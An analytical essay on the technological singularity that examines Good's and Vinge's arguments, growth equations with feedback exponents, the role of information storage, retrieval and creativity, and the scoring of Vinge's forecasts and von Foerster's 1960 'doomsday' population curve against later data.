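# The technological singularity and the growth of information: could storage, retrieval and machine creativity cause a break in history?

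## What the singularity claim says and what it rests on

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, progress accelerates uncontrollably, and people's existing models can no longer predict the future. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Most writing on it concerns artificial minds, but the growth of information could also lead to it if people and machines store more, find more of what they have stored, make new ideas from what they find, and use those ideas to do all of this faster. Whether this process could break with the earlier trend, or would only continue its rapid growth, depends partly on the mathematics of growth and partly on facts about archives, search and invention.

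### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the quickening progress of technology and the changes in human life, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph about von Neumann's fear that people might one day stop valuing abstract science. Ulam mentions no thinking machines and no date, and because he paraphrases the conversation, it is impossible to tell which man chose the word. The remark describes accelerating change, the claim that the rate of technological progress itself rises over time, and guesses that this leads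 to some kind of break.

The machine part of the singularity claim came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at that stage, far faster than any before it. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

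*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) states the argument in the form that later writers repeat. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

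Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His definition implies only that the machine can design something better than itself or anything its human makers could design. It does not settle how much better, or how long the next redesign takes. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The machines would keep improving forever but never gain more than twenty points in total. Good's conclusion therefore needs a further premise about the size and timing of successive gains.

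Vinge used Ulam's word, "singularity", for the change that a machine like Good's would bring. He named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: computers, large computer networks together with their users, very close interfaces between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and wrote that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

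### Four things people mean by it

Vinge's essay uses "singularity" in several senses without separating them, and later authors added more. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg counted nine and sorted them into three main groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Four distinctions among these senses matter for the information argument, because evidence for a singularity in one sense is often not evidence for it in another.

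In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter reserves the word "singularity" for its strict mathematical sense, in which an observable quantity changes infinitely in a finite time. He distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level that can stay finite. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out the strict version, and Sandberg doubts that more than a handful of people, if any, believe in it.

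Mathematicians also use "singularity" for a point where a curve stays finite but has a kink or a jump, so that extrapolating from values before the point gives wrong values after it. The historical counterpart is a discontinuity, a break from the earlier trend. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg reviews, fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three growth regimes, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry. Their doubling times were about 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. On this reading, singularities have happened before without output becoming infinite.

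A limit to prediction is a separate idea and does not require growth. Sandberg describes a market model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand alternately set a price and a quantity. For some supply and demand curves the system is chaotic, so a small error in the estimate of its current state grows exponentially and forecasts fail beyond a certain horizon, even though the market itself is not growing.

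Superhuman intelligence, whose arrival is what Vinge cared about, could also arrive without acceleration. Sandberg formalises a sketch by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, in which human intelligence is constant and machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low start. People notice differences near their own level much more readily than differences far below it, so they would see little progress for a long time, and then the machines would seem to pass them quickly, even though the rate never changed.

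A rising graph can therefore be evidence of accelerating change without supporting the larger claims. Only a particular kind of growth can lead to a runaway.

### Which growth runs away

One equation separates the cases:

dx/dt = k·x^m

Here x is a stock, such as knowledge or computing power, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant. The feedback exponent, m, measures how strongly the size of the stock affects its growth. Sandberg uses the same equation, with different letters, as the reference point for many of the models in his survey.

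At m = 1 the stock grows exponentially, by a constant percentage per period. The solution is x = x0·e^(kt), where x0 is the starting size. The stock keeps doubling at regular intervals but is finite at every date.

Above m = 1 the percentage rate itself rises with the size of the stock, and growth is hyperbolic. Gathering the terms in x on one side gives x^(−m) dx = k dt. Integrating from the starting size x0 at time zero to size x at time t gives

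x0^(−(m−1)) − x^(−(m−1)) = (m−1)·k·t

As x grows without limit, the second term on the left shrinks to zero. What remains is the time at which the formula reaches infinity:

t* = 1/((m−1)·k·x0^(m−1))

With k = 0.02 and x0 = 1, every version of the curve starts out growing at 2 percent a year. The exponent alone then produces these differences:

| Exponent m | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | Size after 40 years | Infinite after |
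|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 1.96 | never |
| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 2.23 | never |
| 1.1 | 33 years | 31 years | 2.30 | 500 years |
| 1.5 | 29 years | 21 years | 2.78 | 100 years |
| 2 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 5.00 | 50 years |

At m = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the series 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ... adds up to 50. Hutter quotes a well-known story by Yudkowsky that follows the same pattern. Computing speed doubles every two years of research. Once human-level machines do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. The story relies on the assumption that m = 2, which means that each doubling needs no more thought than the last and that nobody has to wait for a factory or an experiment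 that still runs at its old speed.

Steady doubling alone is not a singularity. An archive that doubled every three years for a century would end up roughly ten billion times its original size, but no date would mark the point where its growth "took off". From any point on an exponential curve, the past looks flat and the present looks steep. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but the phrase is loose because a runaway in the strict sense needs growth faster than exponential.

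Even growth faster than exponential may not produce a singularity at a finite date. Sandberg reports variants worked out by the roboticist Hans Moravec. If dx/dt = (1 + log x)·x, the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the stock x is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, so that dx/dt = (1 + (log x)²)·x, the stock reaches infinity in finite time. A small change in the assumed feedback can therefore determine whether the model gives a date for the singularity.

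Logistic growth adds a ceiling K to the exponential case: dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K). The stock grows almost exponentially at first, grows fastest at half the ceiling, and then levels off. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might grow this way if the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, because each new one becomes harder to find as fewer remain. Physical limits on storage are too distant to impose a ceiling soon, since by his figure a system with a mass of one kilogram and a size of one metre could hold at most about 10^43 bits.

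These curves are harder to tell apart in data than their formulas suggest. With the same starting values and a ceiling of 100, the logistic curve stands at 2.20 after 40 years, the exponential at 2.23 and the hyperbolic curve with m = 1.1 at 2.30. A modest measurement error would hide the difference between a process that levels off, one that doubles forever, and one that reaches infinity in year 500. After a century the three values are 6.9, 7.4 and 9.3, but an analyst would still have to assume that k had stayed constant throughout.

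Some economists reject exponents above 1 from the outset. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whom Sandberg discusses, argue that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time, so a plausible model must rule this out. Sandberg answers that a model can describe growth well for a long time and fail only near t*, when factors it leaves out begin to matter. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, which mark the limits of the theory. Sandberg's reply is sound, but it means that t* is only the date by which the formula fails and does not predict what comes next. A levelling-off would be as consistent with it as a transformation.

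### Retrieval, quality and creativity

For the information argument, x has to stand for knowledge that someone can use, which a full archive does not guarantee. Retrieval means finding the stored items that bear on a question. Good considered retrieval harder than storage. He estimated that a person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and a machine of the early 1960s could already hold that many, but it lacked the human ability to recall the right one.

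Good used a library to explain the problem. Someone has tagged each document with index terms, and a customer hands over a list of terms of his own. A customer who wonders how many neurons a whale has might offer "whale", "brain" and "neuron". A crude system returns whatever carries those tags. Good preferred to rank the documents by the probability that each is the one sought, D standing for a document and W1 to Wm for the customer's terms:

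log P(D | W1…Wm) = log P(D) + I(D : W1…Wm)

The first term on the right reflects how likely customers are to want the document before they name any search terms, and the second is the information that their search terms supply about the document. The system lists documents in descending order of probability and stops after, say, ten of them, or when their probabilities add up to more than 0.95. Good admitted that estimating these probabilities was "nontrivial to say the least".

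Good also saw that the effort of searching depends on how the search works. If people recalled words by searching their memory one word at a time, recalling the thousandth most common word would take about a thousand times as much effort as recalling the most common. Good inferred from the statistics of language that the effort grows only with the logarithm of a word's rank, which fits a parallel search. Likewise, a growing archive stays useful only if the effort of searching it rises much more slowly than its size.

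Information quality is how true, new and checkable the stored information is, as distinct from how much of it there is. More text can mean less information. Hutter's extreme example is a library of all possible books, which has zero information content. It contains every falsehood as well as every truth, and a reader can identify the right book only by spelling out the text he hoped to find in it.

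The remaining term is creativity, which the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. She also describes three ways of arriving at them:

- Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system.
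- Exploring works within an existing style of thought to find what it permits. The street artist who draws a fresh portrait for every customer in an established manner is doing this.
- Transforming changes the rules of the style, so that ideas become possible which were unthinkable under the old ones. Boden's examples include programs that randomly alter their own rules for making images while a person picks the best results to breed from.

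Combining ideas is the kind of creativity that most obviously fits an archive, but Boden explains why it is harder than it looks. A computer can pair stored ideas endlessly. To do it well, she argues, it needs knowledge about as rich as a person's and comparably subtle ways of making and judging links. Writing in the 2000s, she expected machines to take a long time to meet these requirements. The requirements don't depend on that forecast, and they show why a larger store isn't enough to make a machine creative without better judgment.

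### The argument in five links

Vinge never set out the information argument step by step. He wrote that each improvement in people's ability to access information and pass it on in some sense raises intelligence above its natural level. He also listed growth in archive size among the sources of the Internet's power. The five links below are a reconstruction of the argument needed to get from such remarks to a singularity.

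1. **Storage:** the world's stores of information keep growing.
2. **Retrieval:** search keeps up, so that people and machines can use what the larger stores contain.
3. **Creativity:** machines, alone or with people, turn what they find into new ideas.
4. **Information quality:** the material stays true, new and checkable as its volume rises.
5. **Feedback:** the new ideas speed up the whole process more than proportionally, which in the growth equation means an exponent above 1.

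A weak step in the chain can cancel the gains from a strong one. In an invented example, the number of useful finds grows as the square root of the store, so a fourfold store yields twice the finds. The number of new ideas grows as the square of the finds, because more finds can form more pairs. The two effects cancel, so m, the product of the exponents, is 1 and the stock grows only exponentially. If quality then slips a little, so that sound ideas grow as the 0.9 power of all ideas, m falls to 0.5 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.9. The stock still grows every year, but by a smaller percentage each time.

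There are reasons to expect real exponents to be low. In an exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes, even Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and leading advocate of the singularity, found an exponent above 1 hard to justify in theory. He suggested that the value of a database rises with the logarithm of its size. If each of a network's n users gets value proportional to log n, the network's total value is proportional to n·log n. Growth at a rate proportional to x·log x is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity at any finite date. Sandberg also cites Rescher's law, which implies slower growth. Under this law, the total number of first-rate scientific findings rises with the logarithm of the investment in them, so exponentially growing budgets produce first-rate results at a constant rate.

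On the other side, Sandberg's most solid finding is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. He adds that growth would probably become extremely rapid if skilled minds could be copied cheaply. Both statements are conditional, and neither gives the value of m for any actual process. Sandberg also noted the lack of models of how an intelligence explosion would work.

In 1962 Good considered the possibility that machine intelligence had a low ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. If it did, people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval", with an immense store and only a modicum of intelligence. He thought such machines would almost certainly transform scientific research and trade. They would also write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted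 people. But he did not expect them to set off an explosion, and in that case he looked instead to specially bred human geniuses.

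## Vinge's case for networks as a route to the singularity

Good proposed breeding human geniuses if machine intelligence turned out to have a low limit. Vinge thought that people might pass the human level sooner by working through computers and networks, and he returned to the idea in talks and essays over the next two decades. In his account, growing archives and better access to them provide part of the gain in intelligence that Good had expected from a self-improving machine. Vinge also described in some detail how this could fail.

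### Intelligence amplification

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the version of his essay written for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) used the term intelligence amplification for raising human ability through computers, interfaces and networks. This includes two of his four routes: networks that might "wake up" together with their users, and very close interfaces between people and computers. He thought amplification was very likely an easier route than pure artificial intelligence, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. In his view, building on a working mind ought to be easier than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one.

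Vinge offered modest evidence that better access to information already raises intelligence in some sense. If it does, existing teams of people and machines should show the effect. He suggested that a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. That may well have been true, but such tests are meant for one unaided person. With a machine supplying arithmetic, memory and reference books, the pair could get the top score without being able to do anything that a good research group could not. A singularity also requires each improvement in the pair to speed up the next.

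Vinge did offer a mechanism for acceleration, but he applied it to superhuman minds in general. Natural selection has to test each variation in the real world, whereas people can work through "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same kind of simulation at much higher speed would outpace people by a similar margin. It is harder to see how this applies to a network of people, since a larger archive shortens the time its readers spend searching but does not make them think faster. If a researcher spends a fifth of her time searching, perfect retrieval makes her only 1.25 times as productive, unless what she finds also changes what she can do.

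Vinge's essay lists projects he thought deserved more attention from this point of view. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and decision-support programs in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. He proposed treating a group on a local network as a "combination organism" with shared databases. The last item was the worldwide Internet as a combined tool of people and machines. He wrote that progress there was the fastest on the list and might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

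Vinge's example was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He believed that the computer systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity without the help that administrators gave one another there. He saw connectivity, bandwidth, archive size and computer speed all rising together, and compared the result to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of the living world as a data processor, but a million times faster and with millions of intelligent people in it.

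The passage covers the first three of the five links in the information argument. Archive size is storage, connectivity and bandwidth help with retrieval, and people supply the creativity. Vinge did not discuss whether the material on the network was sound, or whether each gain made the next one easier. Usenet illustrates retrieval well because an administrator with a strange fault could reach the one person who had seen it before. But Usenet helped administrators keep existing systems running, which is some way short of superhuman intelligence.

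Vinge expected a world without superhuman intelligence to have a "glut of technical riches". He took the idea from Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* foresaw an end of progress. Vinge pointed out that Stent himself had named transhuman intelligence as a development that would upset his projections. A network that only gives people more to read therefore leads to Stent's golden age, and a network counts as a route to the singularity only if people and machines together come to understand more than people can.

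### From the creativity machine to Digital Gaia

Vinge (2006) gave the network idea its most optimistic form in *2020 Computing*, an essay for the journal *Nature*. He called the Internet a "creativity machine" made up of a few hundred million computers, the communication system between them, and some millions of people using both. It had already changed science, mainly by making it easier for researchers to collaborate and by linking laboratories, simulations and research databases. Consumer demand had funded it on a scale far beyond the budgets of research programmes.

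Vinge forecast that over the following 15 years processing power would probably grow a thousandfold, and the number of networked devices would grow by even more. Trillions of tiny devices would be able to identify and locate themselves and communicate with their neighbours. He called the result "digital Gaia".

Vinge's argument was partly about databases. In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, a talk to the computing association USENIX, Vinge (2005) proposed organising very large data systems on the principle that reality should be its own database. For example, a warehouse that keeps a list of its pallets has to keep the list correct, but if every pallet transmits its own position, there is no list to go out of date. This would improve both retrieval and information quality, at least for facts about the location and state of objects. It would do much less for ideas, because no sensor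 can detect that a theorem in an old paper answers a current question.

In *The Singularity*, a 2008 special report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Vinge added a fifth scenario to his four routes from 1993. The old network route became the Internet Scenario, in which humanity together with its networks, computers and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the new Digital Gaia Scenario, the network of embedded microprocessors becomes effective enough to count as one.

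Vinge set no threshold for what is "effective enough to count." The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing in the same report, recalled asking Google's Peter Norvig in 2007 whether the company had noticed any unexpected properties emerging in its network, and Norvig said it had not. Brooks also suggested that the singularity might happen without anyone noticing. Vinge accepted this for the pure Internet Scenario, which he thought was the most likely of the five to leave people arguing about whether it had happened. There might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player, which leaves the scenario close to untestable.

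Vinge (2010) renamed the route "Computer Networks plus Humanity". He thought people and the cloud together already showed radical intellectual change in human culture. He also noted that the human side is limited to a few billion people, however good the networks become, while the machine side has much more room to grow. It seems to follow that once nearly everyone has joined, further growth has to come from the machines, and the network route begins to merge with artificial intelligence.

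In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, lasting years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He thought a hard takeoff possible, partly because malicious software can spread so fast. An excerpt from his 2008 essay on Gizmodo mentions the Slammer worm. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. He also favored amplification because it might let researchers keep up with what was happening, and the Internet might bring large numbers of thoughtful people to the problem. His friend Mike Gannis objected that people carry millions of years of violent evolutionary baggage, which a machine designed from scratch need not have, and Vinge considered the objection valid. He recommended public research and benefits for as many people as possible.

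### The logarithm rule

Vinge presented a specific way for all this to fail in both of his 2005 talks. He called it Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law, Moore's Law being the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. The maximum possible effectiveness of a software system, on this rule, rises in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware beneath it, including its speed, bandwidth and memory:

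E = c·log H

Suppose the hardware starts at 10^6 units, so that the logarithm to base 10 is 6:

| Hardware H | log H | Gain in software effectiveness over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 6 | |
| 10^9 | 9 | 1.5 times |
| 10^12 | 12 | 1.33 times |
| 10^15 | 15 | 1.25 times |

Every thousandfold improvement in hardware adds the same amount to effectiveness, so each gain is a smaller share of the effectiveness already reached. The steps are equal whatever unit is used to count hardware, but the exact ratios depend on the unit. If the unit were a thousand times larger, the first step would go from 3 to 6, a doubling.

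If hardware doubles every 18 months, it grows about a thousandfold in 15 years, and the formula becomes E = 6c + 0.2·c·t, with t in years. Exponential growth in hardware therefore produces only linear growth in what the software can do, much as Kurzweil had suggested for the value of a database.

Whether the rule prevents a runaway depends on how software's effectiveness affects the next generation of hardware. If it sets the percentage rate of improvement, then dH/dt = k·H·log H, the same form as for Kurzweil's network, and H does not become infinite at any finite date. If it sets the absolute amount of improvement per year, then dH/dt = k·log H, and the percentage rate falls towards zero. Vinge's failure scenario resembles the second case, since one of the symptoms he listed was software too weak to support radical hardware research. He gave no measurements for the rule and seems to have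 meant it partly as a joke.

In the USENIX talk, Vinge also repeated Edelson's law, which he credited to Steve Edelson, warning that he might have muddled it. It says that if knowledge grows exponentially, so does the number of inventions that people could make but don't. The law describes a failure of retrieval, in which the parts of many inventions are stored somewhere but nobody brings them together.

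### Signs that it is not happening

In 1993 Vinge had already tried to imagine a world without a singularity. He suggested that the brain might compute far more than researchers thought, or that machines might be unable to have minds. In either case, he expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the complex design work needed for further improvement. The world would have very powerful hardware and superb signal processing, but no machine would become conscious. People would probably regard the period as a golden age.

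The 2005 talks added large software projects that fail, demand for hardware that falls behind Moore's Law, and programs that grow more bloated while delivering less. Vinge then devoted a whole talk to the subject. According to the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary by his hosts, he called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams". In it, billion-dollar software projects do not run, which he said had already happened at the FBI, in air traffic control and at the US tax authority. Some large automation projects end in disaster. Hardware development and materials research then lag, and strong artificial intelligence never arrives.

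In Vinge's notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, simple and highly regular structures, such as data storage, would be the last to stop improving. In the long run, people would have very good entertainment and some very large databases, but no software that could exploit the databases properly.

Vinge expected that if the singularity failed to happen, archives would still keep growing for longer than almost anything else. Storage would therefore grow whether he was right or wrong about the singularity, so evidence that could distinguish the two cases has to come from retrieval, new ideas, or the speed of research.

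### The exchange of 1998

In September 1998, members of the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change, argued about Vinge's claims. Robin Hanson later collected 15 of the posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), which include some of the best early objections.

Hanson proposed reading Vinge's claim to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He saw two problems with this. From a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, progress sped up greatly even though the processor, the human brain, ran at the same speed. Over the last century, computers had become enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that computers still made up too little of the world's total thinking power to matter, but that this would change within a few decades. Hanson answered that even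 if computing power dominated the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy would double about every two years. He considered that extraordinary but doubted it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Vinge's reply left the question of speed aside. He reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for some years more, and it would bring forms of progress that people would find qualitatively harder to understand than earlier ones. He then ranked the outcomes, after warning that it was foolish to bet:

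1. a very hard takeoff through fine-grained networks of small devices, the later Digital Gaia;
2. no singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering as they know it and fail to manage complexity;
3. intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines together form a single organism.

The scenario closest to the information argument is the one in which ordinary people and their networks become superhuman. Vinge considered it less likely than the singularity failing to happen, and expected it to come gently if it did come.

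Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a specific analysis to defend, but concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. His complaint is mostly fair. In 1993 Vinge wrote of a runaway that might transform the world in days or months, but neither of his two 1998 claims includes a rate of change.

Another part of the exchange bears on the feedback exponent. Hanson criticized Yudkowsky's story in which computers that design computers repeatedly halve the doubling time. He noted that the world's population had tripled since 1930 and the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. He added that no one would expect it to halve if the number of researchers doubled next year. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the story to illustrate positive feedback, and that it ignored improvements in the quality of thought.

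Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that the feedback loop already existed. Engineers use one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that they could design current chips without the previous ones. He saw no reason why the next step should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". In the growth equation, this working feedback loop had produced an exponent near 1. Vinge's two posts in the collection don't address the point, which remains a serious objection to the argument that tools that improve tools will lead to runaway growth.

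Sullivan also argued that the network route to the singularity might already have happened. No single person understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. Language, money, writing and law let people form organisations that do things beyond any individual mind, and he thought that wiring brains together would make such organisations more efficient without changing them in kind. Vinge recalled an audience member saying in 1982 that this version of the singularity had happened centuries ago.

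The remaining dispute was about prediction. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Vinge had called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". Finney thought the usual comparison with insects suggested otherwise. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it avoids large animals, and that is a good enough model of human behaviour for its needs. People might likewise predict some of what superhuman minds would do. In 1998 Vinge used a weaker phrase, "qualitatively less understandable", and he kept to the weaker version in 2005.

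Michael Lorrey added that the singularity might recede forever, like a horizon, because people who become more intelligent can also see further ahead. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would experience it that way. He still preferred the word "singularity" because the change would probably be as large as that from a chimpanzee to a human, and the person might not still be the same person afterward.

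### Failed forecasts and the "rapture" charge

Before Vinge wrote his 1993 essay, the writer Charles Platt told him that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making claims like his for thirty years. One such claim was Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge included the objection in the essay and gave a specific window, 2005 to 2030, so that nobody could accuse him of predicting a date that was always thirty years away. To his credit, this made his forecast testable, but it did not explain why the forecast should be more accurate than the earlier ones. For that he relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

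In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) attacked this kind of reasoning, describing the singularity as what one gets by taking exponential technological growth to its logical conclusion. Vinge replied in the same special report. He agreed that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasts invites embarrassment, and claimed only that two trends, life's long movement towards complexity and the improvement of hardware, raise the possibility of a singularity. In 2005 he had similarly advised his USENIX audience not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated". By then he preferred to compare several scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each.

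Other critics called the idea religion in disguise. In the IEEE Spectrum report, the science writer John Horgan described it as a religious rather than a scientific vision, a "rapture for nerds". A year earlier, in Locus (2007), the novelist Cory Doctorow had called the singularity a "progressive apocalypse", the end point that a belief in endless improvement needs once people can't imagine any more improvements. Vinge took the comparison with good humour, and one of his 2005 slides describes the singularity as "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism", followed by a smiley. In 2010 he gave a more considered answer, that Digital Gaia resembles animism more than apocalypse and that religious analogies can be found everywhere because technology now touches the deepest questions about mind.

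The reply is adequate within its limits. A resemblance to religion may explain why people want to believe something, and is a good reason to check their dates carefully, but it has no bearing on whether software will keep up with hardware. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more useful objection in the IEEE Spectrum report. He wrote that being able to picture a future is not evidence that it will come, and that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem. Vinge's logarithm rule expresses nearly the same point as a formula.

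### Which forecasts can be scored

Vinge has since died, as the University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future* records, and cannot revise his dates. In 2010 he still stood by the 2005–2030 window, barring catastrophe. These are his main forecasts, with their state in late 2026:

| Made in | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | March 2023 | Missed |
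| 1993 | It does not arrive before 2005 | End of 2004 | Correct |
| 1993 | It does not arrive after 2030 | End of 2030 | Open |
| 1993 | If no singularity is coming, hardware levels off | Early 2000s | No general levelling-off |
| 2005 | Software effectiveness follows the logarithm of hardware | No date | Cannot be scored without a measure of effectiveness |
| 2006 | A thousand times more processing power | 2021 | Correct for supercomputers |
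| 2006 | Connected devices multiply by even more, into the trillions | 2021 | Missed |
| 2008 | Humanity and its networks become a superhuman being | No separate date | Cannot be scored without a threshold |

The first and third rows come from the same paragraph of the 1993 essay. Vinge wrote that he believed the event would happen within the next thirty years, then added in brackets the looser window that most people remember. The stricter thirty-year prediction has already failed, because no machine, network or person had general abilities beyond the human range by March 2023.

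The forecast about processing power assumes a doubling every 18 months, which gives a factor of 1,024 over 15 years. Vinge's sentence does not specify the kind of processing power. On the TOP500 list, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, the combined speed of the 500 fastest machines rose almost exactly a thousandfold, from about 2.8 petaflops in June 2006 to about 2.8 exaflops in June 2021. Part of that rise came from building bigger machines. A single processor core gained far less, because clock speeds had stopped rising in the mid-2000s and manufacturers turned to running many cores in parallel.

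Vinge's forecast about devices was far too high. A thousandfold increase on a few hundred million computers would have meant several hundred billion devices by 2021. The network company Cisco projected only about 29 billion for 2023, two years after Vinge's date. This is a problem for his wider case, because he had ranked fine-grained networks of small devices as the most probable route to the singularity.

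Faster hardware has also narrowed, but not settled, an older disagreement about how close computers are to the human brain's raw power. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, one minority thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, and another suspected they might be ten orders of magnitude short. The fastest supercomputers have gained about seven orders of magnitude since 1993. They passed the brain long ago if the first estimate was right, but still need to become about a thousand times more powerful if the second was.

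The clearest standard for the 2030 deadline is Vinge's 2010 description of creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". As of late 2026, machines beat people at many separate tasks, but nobody has demonstrated a system that meets this standard. A machine could in principle meet it by the deadline and settle the question. A network of people and databases would be much harder to judge because it has no single mind to test. The natural place to look for its effects would be how fast its members make discoveries.

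## Growth curves extrapolated to a date: von Foerster, Kurzweil and their critics

A forecaster who suspects runaway progress can fit a curve to past data and read off the date at which the curve goes to infinity. Physicists have done this with world population and stock prices, and Ray Kurzweil has done something similar with computers and the history of life. The date in the best-known population forecast, November 2026, has passed, so we can now check whether a curve that closely fit two thousand years of data also predicted what came next.

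### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for a formula that would fit them all.

Their reasoning resembles Vinge's case for networks. Most animals compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and form coalitions, and von Foerster and his students compared humanity to a single player in a game against nature. If a larger coalition plays better, growth per head should rise with the number of people, N. They wrote growth per head as a·N^(1/p), which gives

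dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/p)

This is the growth equation with a feedback exponent m of 1 + 1/p. Its solution is

N = C/(t0 − t)^p

where t0 is the date at which the population becomes infinite. The best fit had C = 1.79 × 10^11, p = 0.990 and t0 = 2026.87, with a typical error of about 7 percent. The feedback exponent was therefore almost exactly 2, and each doubling took about half the time remaining before t0.

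The fit left a margin of 5.5 years on either side of the date, far too wide to identify a particular day. The decimal in the date corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes the choice of day as a joke. The 1960 paper also extended the curve backwards, which placed the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Its best-known line is a prediction that future generations would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

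It is still unclear how seriously von Foerster meant all this. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never wrote about human population after the controversy. MacEachern also found a draft in von Foerster's private papers in which humanity was going to "choke" instead. But the joke accompanied a serious proposal that people regulate their own numbers by lowering the birth rate.

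### How the population left the curve

The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual population. The population figures for 1960 and 1970 are World Bank data from *Population, Total for World*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. The later ones are United Nations estimates published by Worldometer.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula compared with actual |
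|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7 percent too low |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.68 | 10 percent too low |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 14 percent too high |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 | 60 percent too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 3.6 times too high |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.23 | 16 times too high |

For three decades the population ran ahead of the doomsday curve. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, of George Washington University, published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts it behind the curve from about 1993. The two accounts differ by about a year, and the population was then so close to the curve that the answer depends on which estimates one uses.

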